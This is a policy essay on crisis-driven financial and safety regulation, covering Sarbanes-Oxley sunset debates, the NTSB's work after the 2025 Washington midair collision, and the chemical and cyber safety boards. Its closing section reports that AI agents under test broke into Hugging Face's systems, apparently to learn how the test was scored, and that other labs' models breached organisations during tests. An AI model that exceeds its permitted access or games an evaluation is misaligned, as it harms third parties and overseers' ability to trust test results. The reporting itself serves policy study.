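Blaming the 2018 law for the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 likewise requires identifying a requirement that the bank escaped because of the law, and showing that it would have exposed the bank's weakness in time. Where the Federal Reserve could have applied stricter standards and chose not to, part of the responsibility lies with supervisors rather than Congress. Managers can also ruin a bank whichever threshold applies.

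The dispute over the number shows why weakening is hard to judge while it is happening, because the same amendment can both correct an excessive rule and concede to lobbyists.

### Romano's case that crisis laws are badly made

Coffee thinks the main danger is that good rules decay, while Romano worries more about bad rules surviving. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) calls her "iron law of financial regulation" the most prominent version of the view that major financial laws result from panicked overreaction.

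She argues that just after a crash, nobody fully understands what caused it, but waiting looks like indifference. Legislators therefore adopt proposals that someone has already drafted, often to solve a different problem. The many steps needed to pass a law also make it difficult to repeal one. It took eight years to exempt even the smallest companies from one of Sarbanes-Oxley's most expensive requirements.

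Romano tested this against Sarbanes-Oxley's rule that every director on a listed company's audit committee, which oversees the company's accounts, must be independent. An independent director has no other paid role or close connection with the company, and Congress assumed that such directors would be less willing to tolerate misconduct. Romano collected 16 studies that measured either the company's performance or signs of bad accounting, such as fraud and corrected financial statements.

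Ten of the studies found that a completely independent committee brought no improvement, and one gave inconsistent results. Five found a benefit, but Romano judged that three of these had serious methodological flaws. Some studies suggested that having a financial expert on the committee mattered more, but Congress had required companies only to disclose whether they had one.

A later University of Michigan paper also found that Sarbanes-Oxley's rules on independent directors and auditors had not been effective, according to Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *Academic Study Finds Sarbanes-Oxley Reforms had Limited Effects on Corporate Governance* (2017). Romano notes that the governance rules apparently made no difference to how well financial companies withstood the 2008 crisis.

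This is good evidence that Congress expected too much from independent committees, but weaker evidence that the rule did serious damage. Stock exchanges had required most listed companies to have such committees since 1999, so the law changed little for many of them. It is also hard to detect whether a rule prevents a rare collapse like Enron's by studying ordinary companies.

Romano's account of bank regulation also gives reason to doubt that haste is the main problem. The Basel accords are international agreements on how much capital banks must hold. Central bankers and other specialists negotiated the second accord from 1998 to 2004, without a crisis in their own banks forcing them to hurry. Romano argues that the accords nevertheless helped cause the 2008 crisis by encouraging banks around the world to hold mortgages and mortgage securities. She concludes that financial markets change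 too quickly for anyone to get the rules right the first time. If she is right, waiting for calm would not produce better laws unless legislators also revised them as they learned more.

### Whether the laws should expire

Romano therefore proposes sunset clauses, which would make a law expire five or six years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. A panel of independent experts would assess the law against criteria written into it, such as whether it had made banks safer and at what cost. If congressional committees ignored the panel's recommendation, the full House and Senate would automatically vote on it.

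Blackman (2011), in *Regulating After Crises*, points to the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the September 11 attacks. Some of its most controversial powers had expiry dates, so Congress and the president had to debate them again in a calmer atmosphere.

Coffee replies that strict financial laws pass only when an enraged majority can overcome the industry, and that a sunset clause would require supporters to win again after most of that majority had lost interest. By Romano's account, Coffee also argues that agencies and Congress usually correct excessive rules fairly quickly without a sunset clause. He thinks the greater danger is that Congress will do too little in the first place.

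Romano objects that Coffee can't claim both that the industry dominates agencies after a crisis and that those agencies can be trusted to correct the law in the public interest. But the two claims are compatible. Companies have a reason to attack any rule that costs them money, whether the rule is useful or pointless, so their lobbying can remove both mistakes and protections. It is much less likely to correct a rule that is too weak, or one that helps large firms by burdening their competitors.

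Coffee and Romano both use Sarbanes-Oxley's internal controls requirement as an example. Congress made auditors report on whether a company's systems for preventing errors and fraud were adequate. In 2004 the new auditing board interpreted this as requiring a full audit, which was very expensive for small companies. Coffee argues that such mistakes get corrected, citing the board's decision to relax its standard in 2006 and a 2012 law that exempted many newer companies. Romano replies that the board acted largely because Congress was threatening to intervene. Small companies paid for years, but the correction came without a sunset clause.

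Romano also disputes Coffee's view that only one side is organised. Unions, public pension funds and lawyers who sue companies lobby on financial rules in normal times too, and businesses often disagree among themselves. Nine of the 15 largest political donors from 1989 to 2014 were unions, and only three were corporations. That list exaggerates the balance because it ranks organisations individually, leaving out the combined giving of thousands of smaller corporate donors. Unions also have many priorities besides bank capital. Her stronger evidence is a study by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, who found that spending did not explain which lobbyists succeeded.

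Experience with sunset clauses is somewhat reassuring. In the late 1970s, 35 American states passed sunset laws that required reviews of their agencies. The reviews led to some improvements, and states abolished some agencies but no major ones. In 1974, Congress created the Commodity Futures Trading Commission with an expiry date, and it has kept renewing the agency. Romano acknowledges that the research is limited and mostly qualitative. Routine reviews of state agencies are also a much easier test than the renewal of a law that a wealthy industry wants removed.

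Dodd-Frank shows how risky the proposal could be. A sunset after five or six years would have fallen in 2015 or 2016, when Republicans controlled Congress and Barack Obama was president. Congress and Obama would have had to agree on a replacement or let the law lapse. The Volcker Rule took effect only in July 2015, so the experts would have had almost no evidence about it. Even a good law would be hard to renew, because renewal would involve the same many steps that make bad laws hard to repeal.

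Coffee would instead create a permanent watchdog for each major reform. The president would appoint its first members around the time the law passed, and they would choose their own successors, so that a new administration could not simply replace them. Industry fees would pay for it. The watchdog would publicly assess proposed rules and might have the power to delay a bad one for up to a year. Regulators would then face some opposing pressure when lobbyists asked for concessions.

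Such a body would depend heavily on its reputation, and Congress could still abolish it. The nuclear regulator's plan to narrow the work of its outside safety advisers in 2026 suggests a government can also weaken a watchdog without abolishing it. But if Congress does nothing, the law stays in force under Coffee's arrangement and expires under Romano's. Coffee's default is safer for rules meant to prevent rare disasters, because supporters are hardest to mobilise during long periods without a disaster. Romano's review panel would still be valuable without the expiry date, especially if Congress had to vote on its recommendations.

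## The National Transportation Safety Board and the Washington midair collision

Presidents appointed the commissions on Three Mile Island and Deepwater Horizon after the accidents, and each commission's official work ended with its report. Transport accidents in the United States go instead to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a permanent public body that finds the causes of accidents and recommends changes but does not regulate. The NTSB keeps investigators on call and can press the same recommendation for decades. The midair collision near Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people, is a good test of how much that persistence achieves. Since 2008, the board had been recommending equipment that might have prevented the collision.

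### An investigator that cannot make rules

When Congress created the NTSB in 1967, it placed the board inside the Department of Transportation. The department regulated transport, so the board's investigators might have to criticise it. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, Congress made the board a separate agency in 1974, reasoning that an investigator had to be "totally separate and independent".

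The board determines an accident's probable cause and recommends changes. It can't write regulations, fine anyone or ground an aircraft. In aviation those powers belong to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the Department of Transportation. The board also doesn't decide legal liability, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives witnesses and companies one less reason to hide mistakes.

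Manufacturers, airlines and unions help with investigations under what the board calls the party system. They lend specialists who know the aircraft and can help collect facts, but they may not send lawyers or insurers, and the board's own staff write the analysis. The system risks some bias because an aircraft maker has an interest in the result. But the board has only a few hundred employees, who can't be experts on every aircraft, ship and pipeline. The board can subpoena evidence that a company withholds.

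The board's recommendations have no legal force. The Secretary of Transportation may refuse them, but must answer each one in writing within 90 days. The engineers who gave warnings before the Three Mile Island accident had no right to a reply.

The agency is small. It had 412 employees in June 2025, down from a high of 445 in fiscal year 2024, and the president requested $145 million for it for 2026, according to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025). The president nominates its five members for five-year terms, and the Senate confirms them. Because the Supreme Court has affirmed that presidents may dismiss the heads of independent agencies, the members may now have less protection from dismissal than Congress intended.

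Recipients have carried out 82 per cent of the more than 13,000 recommendations that the board has closed. This figure excludes open recommendations and gives a change to a training manual the same weight as an expensive requirement for every airliner. In 2025 the board closed 113 recommendations after a satisfactory response and 12 after an unsatisfactory one, a success rate of 90 per cent. In aviation alone, the numbers were 17 and 8, or 68 per cent.

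### What a temporary commission can't do

A permanent board can take longer to report than a temporary commission. The NTSB took a year to complete its report on the Washington collision, whereas the Kemeny Commission reported about seven months after Three Mile Island and the oil spill commission about nine months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion. But the NTSB could give advice before finishing its investigation. On 7 March 2025, 37 days after the collision, it issued two urgent recommendations to separate helicopters from airliners near the airport, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately. In 2010, 37 days after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, President Obama had only just appointed the oil spill commission.

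The board also investigates accidents that are probably too minor to prompt a presidential commission. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries. The board found that four bolts meant to secure the panel were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft, and it made 19 new recommendations.

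The board differs most from the oil spill commission in what it does after its report. It judges whether each response to its recommendations is acceptable and can keep a recommendation open for years. It also sends Congress an annual list of recommendations that the Department of Transportation and the Coast Guard failed to carry out satisfactorily. The oil spill commissioners published grades for Congress and the industry, but by then they no longer had any official standing.

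### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The same pattern recurred a few years later at the Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island nuclear plants.

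The FAA responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics use it to report mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes their names before sharing the reports. NASA has no power over a pilot's licence, so pilots can be more open with it than with the FAA. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and files a report within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a fine or suspend the licence. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

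The reporting system is better at revealing that a danger exists than at measuring how common it is, because people choose whether to report. Someone also has to act on the reports. After the Washington collision, the board's staff searched incident reports and aircraft position data for earlier close encounters between helicopters and airliners. The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), criticises the FAA and the Army for not sharing and analysing such data before the collision.

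### The collision on 29 January 2025

American Airlines flight 5342 was arriving from Wichita, Kansas, with 64 people on board. An Army Black Hawk helicopter with a crew of three was flying south along the Potomac River for a pilot's annual evaluation with night vision goggles. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, the board's chairwoman, Homendy (2026), gave senators a detailed account of what followed.

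About five minutes before the collision, the controller asked the airliner's crew to land on runway 33 instead of runway 1. Three minutes later he told the helicopter crew about a jet "circling" to runway 33, but they did not hear the word "circling" because of poor reception. The jet was one of five aircraft approaching from the south in the dark. The helicopter's instructor pilot said the crew could see the jet and asked to keep clear of it by eye, and the controller agreed.

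About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they still had the jet in sight and told them to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter briefly pressed a microphone switch, which blocked part of that instruction. The instructor again said the crew could see the jet. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

The controller was handling both helicopters and aeroplanes, with up to 12 aircraft at a time. He later told investigators that he felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision. The tower had enough staff that night to divide the two jobs, so the board attributed his workload to a decision to combine them, not to a staff shortage.

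The board looked beyond the controller and the helicopter crew and attributed much of the probable cause to the FAA. The broadcaster KEYT reported that the FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, had not regularly reviewed it, and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk of a midair collision. The FAA had also relied too much on pilots seeing and avoiding each other. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation* adds that the Army had not told its pilots about errors in their instruments.

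The board approved 48 new recommendations in January 2026, according to AVweb, which brought the total to 50 with the two urgent ones. It addressed 33 of the 50 to the FAA, eight to the Army, five to a Pentagon board on aviation policy, and four to other bodies.

### Advice the FAA had not followed

Aircraft in busy airspace must carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position. ADS-B In receives these broadcasts and shows pilots the traffic around them. The board has recommended requiring ADS-B In since 2008, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*, and repeated the recommendation after a 2019 midair collision near Ketchikan, Alaska. The FAA had not adopted the recommendation.

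Homendy told senators that the accident would not have happened if the airliner had carried ADS-B In. In the board's modelling, the system could have alerted the crew 59 seconds before the collision and again at 35 seconds, according to UA.News' *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment* (2026). The airliner's existing warning system worked properly, but it could not tell the pilots how to manoeuvre at that altitude. An earlier alert would have given them a much better chance of finding the helicopter in time, but would not have guaranteed it.

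The helicopter was not using ADS-B Out. *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (Funk, 2026) attributes this to security concerns, even though it was only a training flight. ADS-B In is less useful if nearby aircraft are not broadcasting, so any remedy also had to address military flights.

The FAA has to consider costs that the board can largely ignore, so it is not always wrong to reject the board's recommendations. But the costs of ADS-B In seem modest. Fitting it to an existing airliner costs around $50,000, and Homendy said a private pilot could buy a portable receiver for as little as $400.

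### Two bills in Congress

The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025, before the board had finished its investigation. The bill required aircraft that already had to carry ADS-B Out to have ADS-B In by the end of 2031. It also repealed a provision of the annual defence law that let military helicopters fly in Washington's airspace without broadcasting their position.

Sam Graves, the Republican chairman of the House transportation committee, objected to the burden the bill would place on private flying. The Pentagon then withdrew its support because of the requirements for military aircraft, and the bill failed in the House by one vote.

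House leaders had their own proposal, the ALERT Act. The board publicly objected to the original text but later supported a revised version, which the House passed. The revised bill would require military crews to broadcast their location on nonsensitive missions. Senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat on the Senate's transportation committee, still opposed it because they thought it left out critical improvements.

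*NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* (Ryan, 2026) reports that neither chamber had accepted the other's bill by late July 2026, when the board urged them to reconcile the two. In October the Army released its own investigation, which found "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management". Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026) describes the report as giving the negotiations new urgency.

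On 17 November the leaders of both transportation committees announced an agreement in principle to require ADS-B In on civilian aircraft. The agreement did not settle the rules for military aircraft, which the armed services committees were still negotiating, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*.

A week later it emerged that the Army wanted to resume helicopter training near the airport as early as 1 December. The FAA had suspended those flights in May 2025, after a Black Hawk came too close to the airport and two airliners had to abort their landings. CBS News' *Army wants to resume training flights* reports that the FAA had not yet received a formal request. Homendy replied in a statement that 47 of the board's recommendations were still open. The local blogger Prince Of Petworth (2026) published the statement in full in *NTSB on proposed resumption of military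 helicopter training flights near DCA*. Members of Congress also objected. The Army postponed the flights and was aiming for January, according to AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*.

By 2 December 2026, 22 months after the collision, Congress had still not passed a law, whereas the Oil Pollution Act had taken almost 17 months. Any bill that had not passed by early January would have to start again in a new Congress. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* notes that Democrats were due to take control of both chambers.

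### What the board changed

The board helped keep the collision on the agenda much longer than public interest alone probably would have. Its three-day hearing in the summer of 2025 and its final meeting, timed for the first anniversary, gave journalists new findings to report. NDTV's *US Congress Agrees On Civilian Plane Locator Mandate After 2025 Midair Collision* quotes Homendy on the danger that the collision would become a tragedy that "fades from public attention". The victims' families, the pilots' union and several senators were also campaigning, so the board was not solely responsible for keeping the issue alive.

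The board had a clearer effect on what Congress discussed. Negotiators based a compromise on its 50 recommendations, and in November they agreed on the requirement it had proposed in 2008. The revision of the ALERT Act also suggests that House leaders wanted the board's approval. In Kingdon's terms, the board had a solution ready when the policy window opened. Unlike the main requirement of the 1962 drug law, that solution addressed the event that had opened the window.

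The board could not create the political opportunity for reform itself. For more than 16 years, the FAA had declined to require ADS-B In, and Congress came close to overruling it only after 67 people died in the collision. Even then, the Pentagon's opposition was enough to stop a bill that every senator had been willing to let pass. The board could publicise the Army's plan to resume flights, but the FAA had to decide whether to allow them.

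New rules often take longer than ten months, so the FAA and the Army may be well advanced on some of the 47 recommendations that remain open. The FAA has already restricted helicopters near the airport and stopped controllers from relying only on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft. But it could relax these measures without Congress, much as Interior secretaries revised the offshore drilling rules.

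### Whether aviation is a special case

Aviation may be an unusually easy field to learn from, because accidents are frequent and often alike, and none threatens society as a whole. The board has investigated more than 154,000 aviation accidents since 1967. In 2025 it issued 1,357 aviation reports, only six of which led to new recommendations. With that many cases, investigators can recognise patterns and check later whether a remedy worked. A board for advanced AI would start with far fewer comparable accidents, and the systems involved might change before it finished a report.

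This is a strong reason not to expect the same record elsewhere, but it does not mean that a board needs a long series of disasters. The Washington collision was the deadliest air accident on American soil since 2001. The board had been recommending ADS-B In for years before it, without waiting for an accident involving an airliner. Investigators in a newer field could also learn from smaller accidents and near misses, if companies reported them.

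Getting others to act would be harder. Aviation has an experienced board, detailed evidence and a public that cares about safety, yet the FAA did not use an affordable remedy until after a disaster. A standing board can make the response to a disaster faster and better informed, but it can prevent the first disaster only if a regulator is willing to act on its warnings.

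## The chemical and cyber safety boards and why they proved fragile

The federal government has modeled two other investigation boards on the NTSB, and neither has been nearly as secure. Congress created the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) in 1990, but the board did not open until 1998, and President Trump has proposed closing it six times. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which examined major computer intrusions, lasted about three years before the government dismissed its members during an investigation.

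### From Bhopal to a board without money

In December 1984 methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas, leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The American company Union Carbide controlled the plant and made the same chemical at Institute, West Virginia. In August 1985 a different chemical leaked at Institute and sent more than 100 people to hospital.

Bhopal, like thalidomide, was a mostly foreign disaster that changed American law. Congress responded in 1986 with a law that required communities to plan for chemical accidents and companies to report which hazardous substances they stored and released. The law did not require companies to make their plants safer. Congress took up the more ambitious goal of prevention only in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, six years after Bhopal and after further accidents in the United States, including a 1989 explosion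 at a Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas, that killed 23 workers.

The 1990 amendments required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, to write rules for preventing chemical accidents. They also created the CSB. According to WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia’s chemical disasters* (2026), Congress was frustrated that existing agencies were not investigating these accidents adequately. The CSB can't fine anyone or write rules, but the EPA and OSHA must respond to its recommendations within 180 days. Under the statute, as quoted by Mondaq, neither agency controls the board, and the president can remove members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

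For the next seven years, the board had no money to open. The Clinton administration had the EPA and OSHA jointly investigate major accidents instead. The CSB began work in 1998, 13 years after Bhopal. It has persisted, as Downs would have expected, but Congress had to create it and then separately fund it, and the funding came long after the disasters had left the news.

### Six proposals to close the board

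The CSB has about $14 million a year and fewer than 50 employees, roughly a tenth of the NTSB's resources. President Trump tried to end its funding every year of his first term and again in his budget for 2026. That budget would have closed the board by 30 September 2026, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board faces elimination in White House FY 2026 budget proposal*.

Even the CSB itself requested zero dollars for 2026 and said that its work duplicated that of the EPA and OSHA, The Spokesman-Review reported. Its leaders evidently did not believe this. In June 2025 the chairman, Steve Owens, released a video arguing that the board "more than pays for itself" by preventing accidents.

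Congress refused to close the Chemical Safety Board. The House proposed cutting its budget to $8.2 million, while a Senate committee voted 26 to 2 for a bill that kept it at $14.4 million. The final law, which Trump signed on 23 January 2026, provided $14 million, according to King & Spalding's *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget* (2026). In *Chemical Safety Board Funding*, IHMM, a professional body for hazardous materials managers, describes lobbying both chambers for the money and gives the votes as 397 to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate. These margins exaggerate support for the board, since the same bill funded several large departments.

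Trump again proposed closing the CSB in the 2027 budget, and a House subcommittee again approved only $8.2 million for it. Then, on 26 May 2026, a 900,000-gallon tank of caustic liquid failed at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, killing 11 people. The CSB opened an investigation within a day. Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board* reports warnings from former board members and investigators that the cut could delay or narrow the Longview report.

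Eight days after the disaster, the House Appropriations Committee restored the full $14 million. Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, the Democrat who represents Longview, proposed the amendment (Office of Rep. Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, *Gluesenkamp Perez Secures Full Funding for Federal Agency Investigating Mill Incident*, 2026). The disaster made the cut harder to defend, but it may not have been decisive, because Congress had rejected an almost identical cut a few months earlier.

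The 2027 budget was still unsettled in late November 2026. A stopgap law was funding federal agencies until 11 December, as National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* explains. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) had published its version of the relevant bill on 12 November, and the two chambers would have to reconcile their versions.

The board was still completing investigations. In September it published its report on a June 2025 explosion at a Shell plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania. Hale (2026), in *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast*, puts the property damage at $95 million, nearly seven times the board's annual budget.

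But the CSB had also lacked a quorum since Catherine Sandoval resigned in July 2025, leaving only two of its five seats filled, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. It had also lacked a quorum for about a year before she joined in 2023. Money also limits the board's work. Sandoval told the Seattle Times that companies report about eight chemical incidents a month and that the board can investigate only a small share of them. A single major case can occupy 20 investigators.

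### Three fires and a recommendation

In 2019, large fires broke out at a storage terminal in Deer Park, Texas (March), a Philadelphia refinery (June), and a chemical plant in Port Neches, Texas (November). The CSB found that all three sites lacked equipment for shutting off the flow of hazardous material from a safe distance, and that workers could not safely reach the existing valves. Some of the fires burned for days and others for more than a month, according to Processing Magazine's *CSB urges chemical plants to expand remote isolation equipment use*.

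The board compiled these findings in a 2024 study, five years after the fires, and recommended that the EPA and OSHA require remote shutoff equipment where it was needed. Both recommendations were still open more than two years later, according to the Bureaucracy Times blog post *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (2026). In November 2026 the CSB released a video repeating its call for federal rules and urging companies to install the equipment without waiting for them.

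Federal safety rules often take years to write, so an open recommendation has not necessarily been rejected. But the EPA was planning to loosen its accident prevention rules, and earlier in 2026 the CSB had warned that this would be "a significant step backwards".

Companies can ignore the board's recommendations. In April 2021 an explosion at a Yenkin-Majestic resin plant in Columbus, Ohio, killed one worker and put eight others in hospital. The CSB sent the company five recommendations in December 2023 and wrote again in February 2026. On 1 September the company pleaded guilty to federal criminal charges over the explosion. The board sent a third letter nine days later, and Processing Magazine's *CSB renews call for safety action after fatal Ohio resin plant explosion* reports that the board received no reply to that letter either.

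The CSB has had more success with companies, trade associations and state regulators. They have adopted many of the more than 1,000 recommendations it has issued since 1998.

### Whether the board duplicates the regulators

The White House argues that the EPA and OSHA can already investigate chemical accidents, and that the CSB recommends policies it has no authority to create or enforce. Some of the work does overlap. The EPA, OSHA and Washington state's labour department were also investigating at Longview, so several teams were probably interviewing the same witnesses and examining the same wreckage.

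Jordan Barab, a former senior OSHA official, told WTOP that the EPA and OSHA mainly determine whether a company broke existing rules. The CSB also looks for causes that no rule covers, such as tired workers or postponed maintenance. Marty Cohen, a professor of occupational health, made the same point about Longview in KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026).

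The fires of 2019 support this distinction. The CSB asked for a federal requirement to install remote shutoff equipment because existing rules did not clearly impose one. An inspector checking only for violations could therefore have missed the main reason the fires burned so long.

Regulators also have an interest in avoiding the conclusion that their own rules were too weak. Congress could reduce the overlap by ordering OSHA to investigate root causes, but OSHA would then have to judge its own rules. Congress made the NTSB independent for the same reason. An office inside the EPA would find it much harder to criticize the agency publicly, as the CSB did in 2026.

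Both workers and companies have defended the CSB. Steve Sallman of the United Steelworkers union said in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts* that relying on the regulators alone would mean continuing to learn "fatalities by fatalities". Chemistry World's *Congress rescues industry watchdog earmarked for closure by Trump administration* reports that the chemical industry considers the board's reports a valuable resource. The board gives companies free research and cannot fine them, which helps explain their support.

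The stronger criticism is that the CSB's findings often lead to no action. This happened with the remote shutoff recommendations, but closing the board would not make the EPA or OSHA any more likely to act.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021, after Russian hackers broke into federal agencies through software made by SolarWinds. The Department of Homeland Security launched it in February 2022. Its part-time members were senior officials and security experts from private companies. The deputy chair worked for Google, which competes with companies the board might have to examine. The board could not subpoena evidence, so it depended on companies to cooperate.

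The Cyber Safety Review Board's first two reports dealt with a flaw in Log4j, free software that companies use worldwide, and with a group of hackers called Lapsus$. The third report, which had the most impact, covered a breach in May 2023, when hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's email service and read messages at American government institutions. The hackers had obtained a cryptographic key that let them forge login credentials.

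The board's April 2024 report concluded that "Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and requires an overhaul", and that the company had learned of the theft from a customer instead of detecting it. The board had no subpoena power, but it could still write a harsh report because Microsoft cooperated, which a company with more to hide might not have done.

In May 2024 Microsoft announced that part of its senior executives' pay would depend on progress in security. Its president, Brad Smith, told a House committee the next month that the company accepted responsibility for every problem the report described. Microsoft had begun a security programme in November 2023, before the report, so the board can't take credit for all the changes, but it gave customers and legislators an independent account to compare with Microsoft's own.

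The board was next due to explain how Salt Typhoon, another Chinese hacking group, had penetrated American telephone companies. On 21 January 2025, President Trump's first full day in office, news emerged that the board's members had been dismissed, and the review was never finished. The Department of Homeland Security had dismissed the members of all its advisory committees at once, so it may not have been judging this board in particular.

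Several Democratic senators asked the department to restore the board in 2025, and in September 2026 Senator Ed Markey proposed a new one for AI-driven attacks (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). But the country still had no such board in November 2026, according to *Quo iisti CSRB?* by Paul Rosenzweig (2026), a former Homeland Security official. That month Microsoft's email, the air traffic system, JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency all had failures within days of each other. Rosenzweig complains that the public had to rely on the organisations' own explanations. He admits that the old board was imperfect, and it might not have chosen to review these outages, but nobody else was responsible for checking whether they were connected.

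### Why one board survived

The two boards differed in most of the ways that might plausibly affect survival:

| | Chemical Safety Board | Cyber Safety Review Board |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Congress | Executive order |
| Funding | Its own annual budget from Congress | Money and staff from the Department of Homeland Security |
| Subpoena power | Yes | No |
| Links to industry | Full-time members and its own investigators | Part-time members, some employed by technology companies |
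| Organised supporters | A union, professional bodies, the chemical industry and legislators from affected districts | Some senators and security experts |
| Position in late 2026 | Open, with two of five members | No members since January 2025 |

The link between legal basis and survival is the easiest to trace. Trump needed Congress's agreement to close the CSB and repeatedly asked for it without success, but he could empty the cyber board on his own. The Oil Pollution Act outlasted the reorganisation of the offshore drilling agency for much the same reason.

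The CSB's first seven years show that an act of Congress was still not enough by itself. A separate budget lets the board hire its own investigators, but it also gives opponents a yearly chance to cut the board's funding. So far, the annual vote has protected the CSB because its supporters could organise to defend the budget.

Those supporters probably helped. IHMM lobbied for the 2026 budget, and Gluesenkamp Perez won back the 2027 money in committee. The CSB also has an unusually large public audience, with more than 76 million YouTube views of its accident videos, according to Chemical Processing's *CSB's BP-Husky Safety Video Surpasses 500,000 Views*. But it is impossible to say whether equally strong support would have saved the cyber board, because Congress never had to vote on closing it.

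The claim that subpoena power or distance from industry helps a board survive is conjecture. Subpoenas affect what investigators can find out, but neither board's history shows that they affected whether it stayed open. Industry members could make a board look biased or win it powerful allies. The cyber board was also much younger than the CSB and had just embarrassed one of the country's largest companies. Nobody can separate these influences with only two cases that differ in so many ways.

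Fading attention explains the CSB's troubles better than the cyber board's. The CSB waited years for money after the accidents that inspired it, and its budget stayed flat from 2023 while prices rose. The cyber board lost its members while Salt Typhoon was still in the news, so public interest in a danger does not necessarily extend to the people investigating it.

Even a board with a firm legal basis depends on the president for its members. A president who cannot close the CSB can leave its seats empty, and its members, like the NTSB's, may now be easier to dismiss. Congress can restore the CSB's budget every year, but only the president can nominate people to fill its three vacancies.

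## The AI agent attacks of 2026 and the response in Congress

In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into another company's systems during a test. An AI agent is a program that works through a task in many steps without a person directing each one. Members of Congress proposed several bills in response, but Congress had passed none by 4 December 2026. Because the case is unfinished, it is evidence of how a response to a danger from frontier AI begins, but not yet of how long one lasts.

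### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the test used an unreleased model. OpenAI's August technical report dates the attack to 11 to 13 July. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

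Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. House members wrote in a letter that OpenAI had not known for roughly a week that its model was responsible, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. They also mentioned disclosures by Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic had said on 30 July that its models breached three organisations during badly configured tests, the Anadolu Agency reported.

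The attack fits most of Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was sudden and unusual, and it showed that greater harm was possible. Policymakers and the public learned of it at about the same time, although both depended on the companies to tell them. But the immediate victim was a software company, which is much less sympathetic than a poisoned child, and television had little to show.

### Laws and drafts from before the attack

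Some states had already regulated frontier AI without waiting for a disaster. According to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's guide to the new rules, California's law took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

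AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirms that all three states had enacted their laws by October. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) listed all three in a question-and-answer document prepared in early June, so state legislators had written them before the attack. The European Union's AI Act became law earlier, in 2024, and since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents.

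These laws count against a purely crisis-driven account of AI regulation. Legislators wrote them in response to expert warnings and the technology's rapid progress, without an AI catastrophe forcing them to act. But the state laws are fairly modest. They mostly require companies to describe their own precautions, report what goes wrong and, in Illinois, let an outsider check. The 1938 drug law went much further by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

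Meanwhile, the federal government was trying to limit state regulation of AI. In December 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that they considered onerous (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Governors and legislators from both parties objected. On 2 June 2026 he signed another order, which set up a voluntary system for developers to give the government early access to powerful models. The order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing.

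Congress also had a draft bill, the 269-page Great American AI Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June. According to Roll Call (2026), it would have overridden for three years state laws on how companies develop AI models, but left states free to regulate how people use them. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of any approach that imposed strict requirements on companies.

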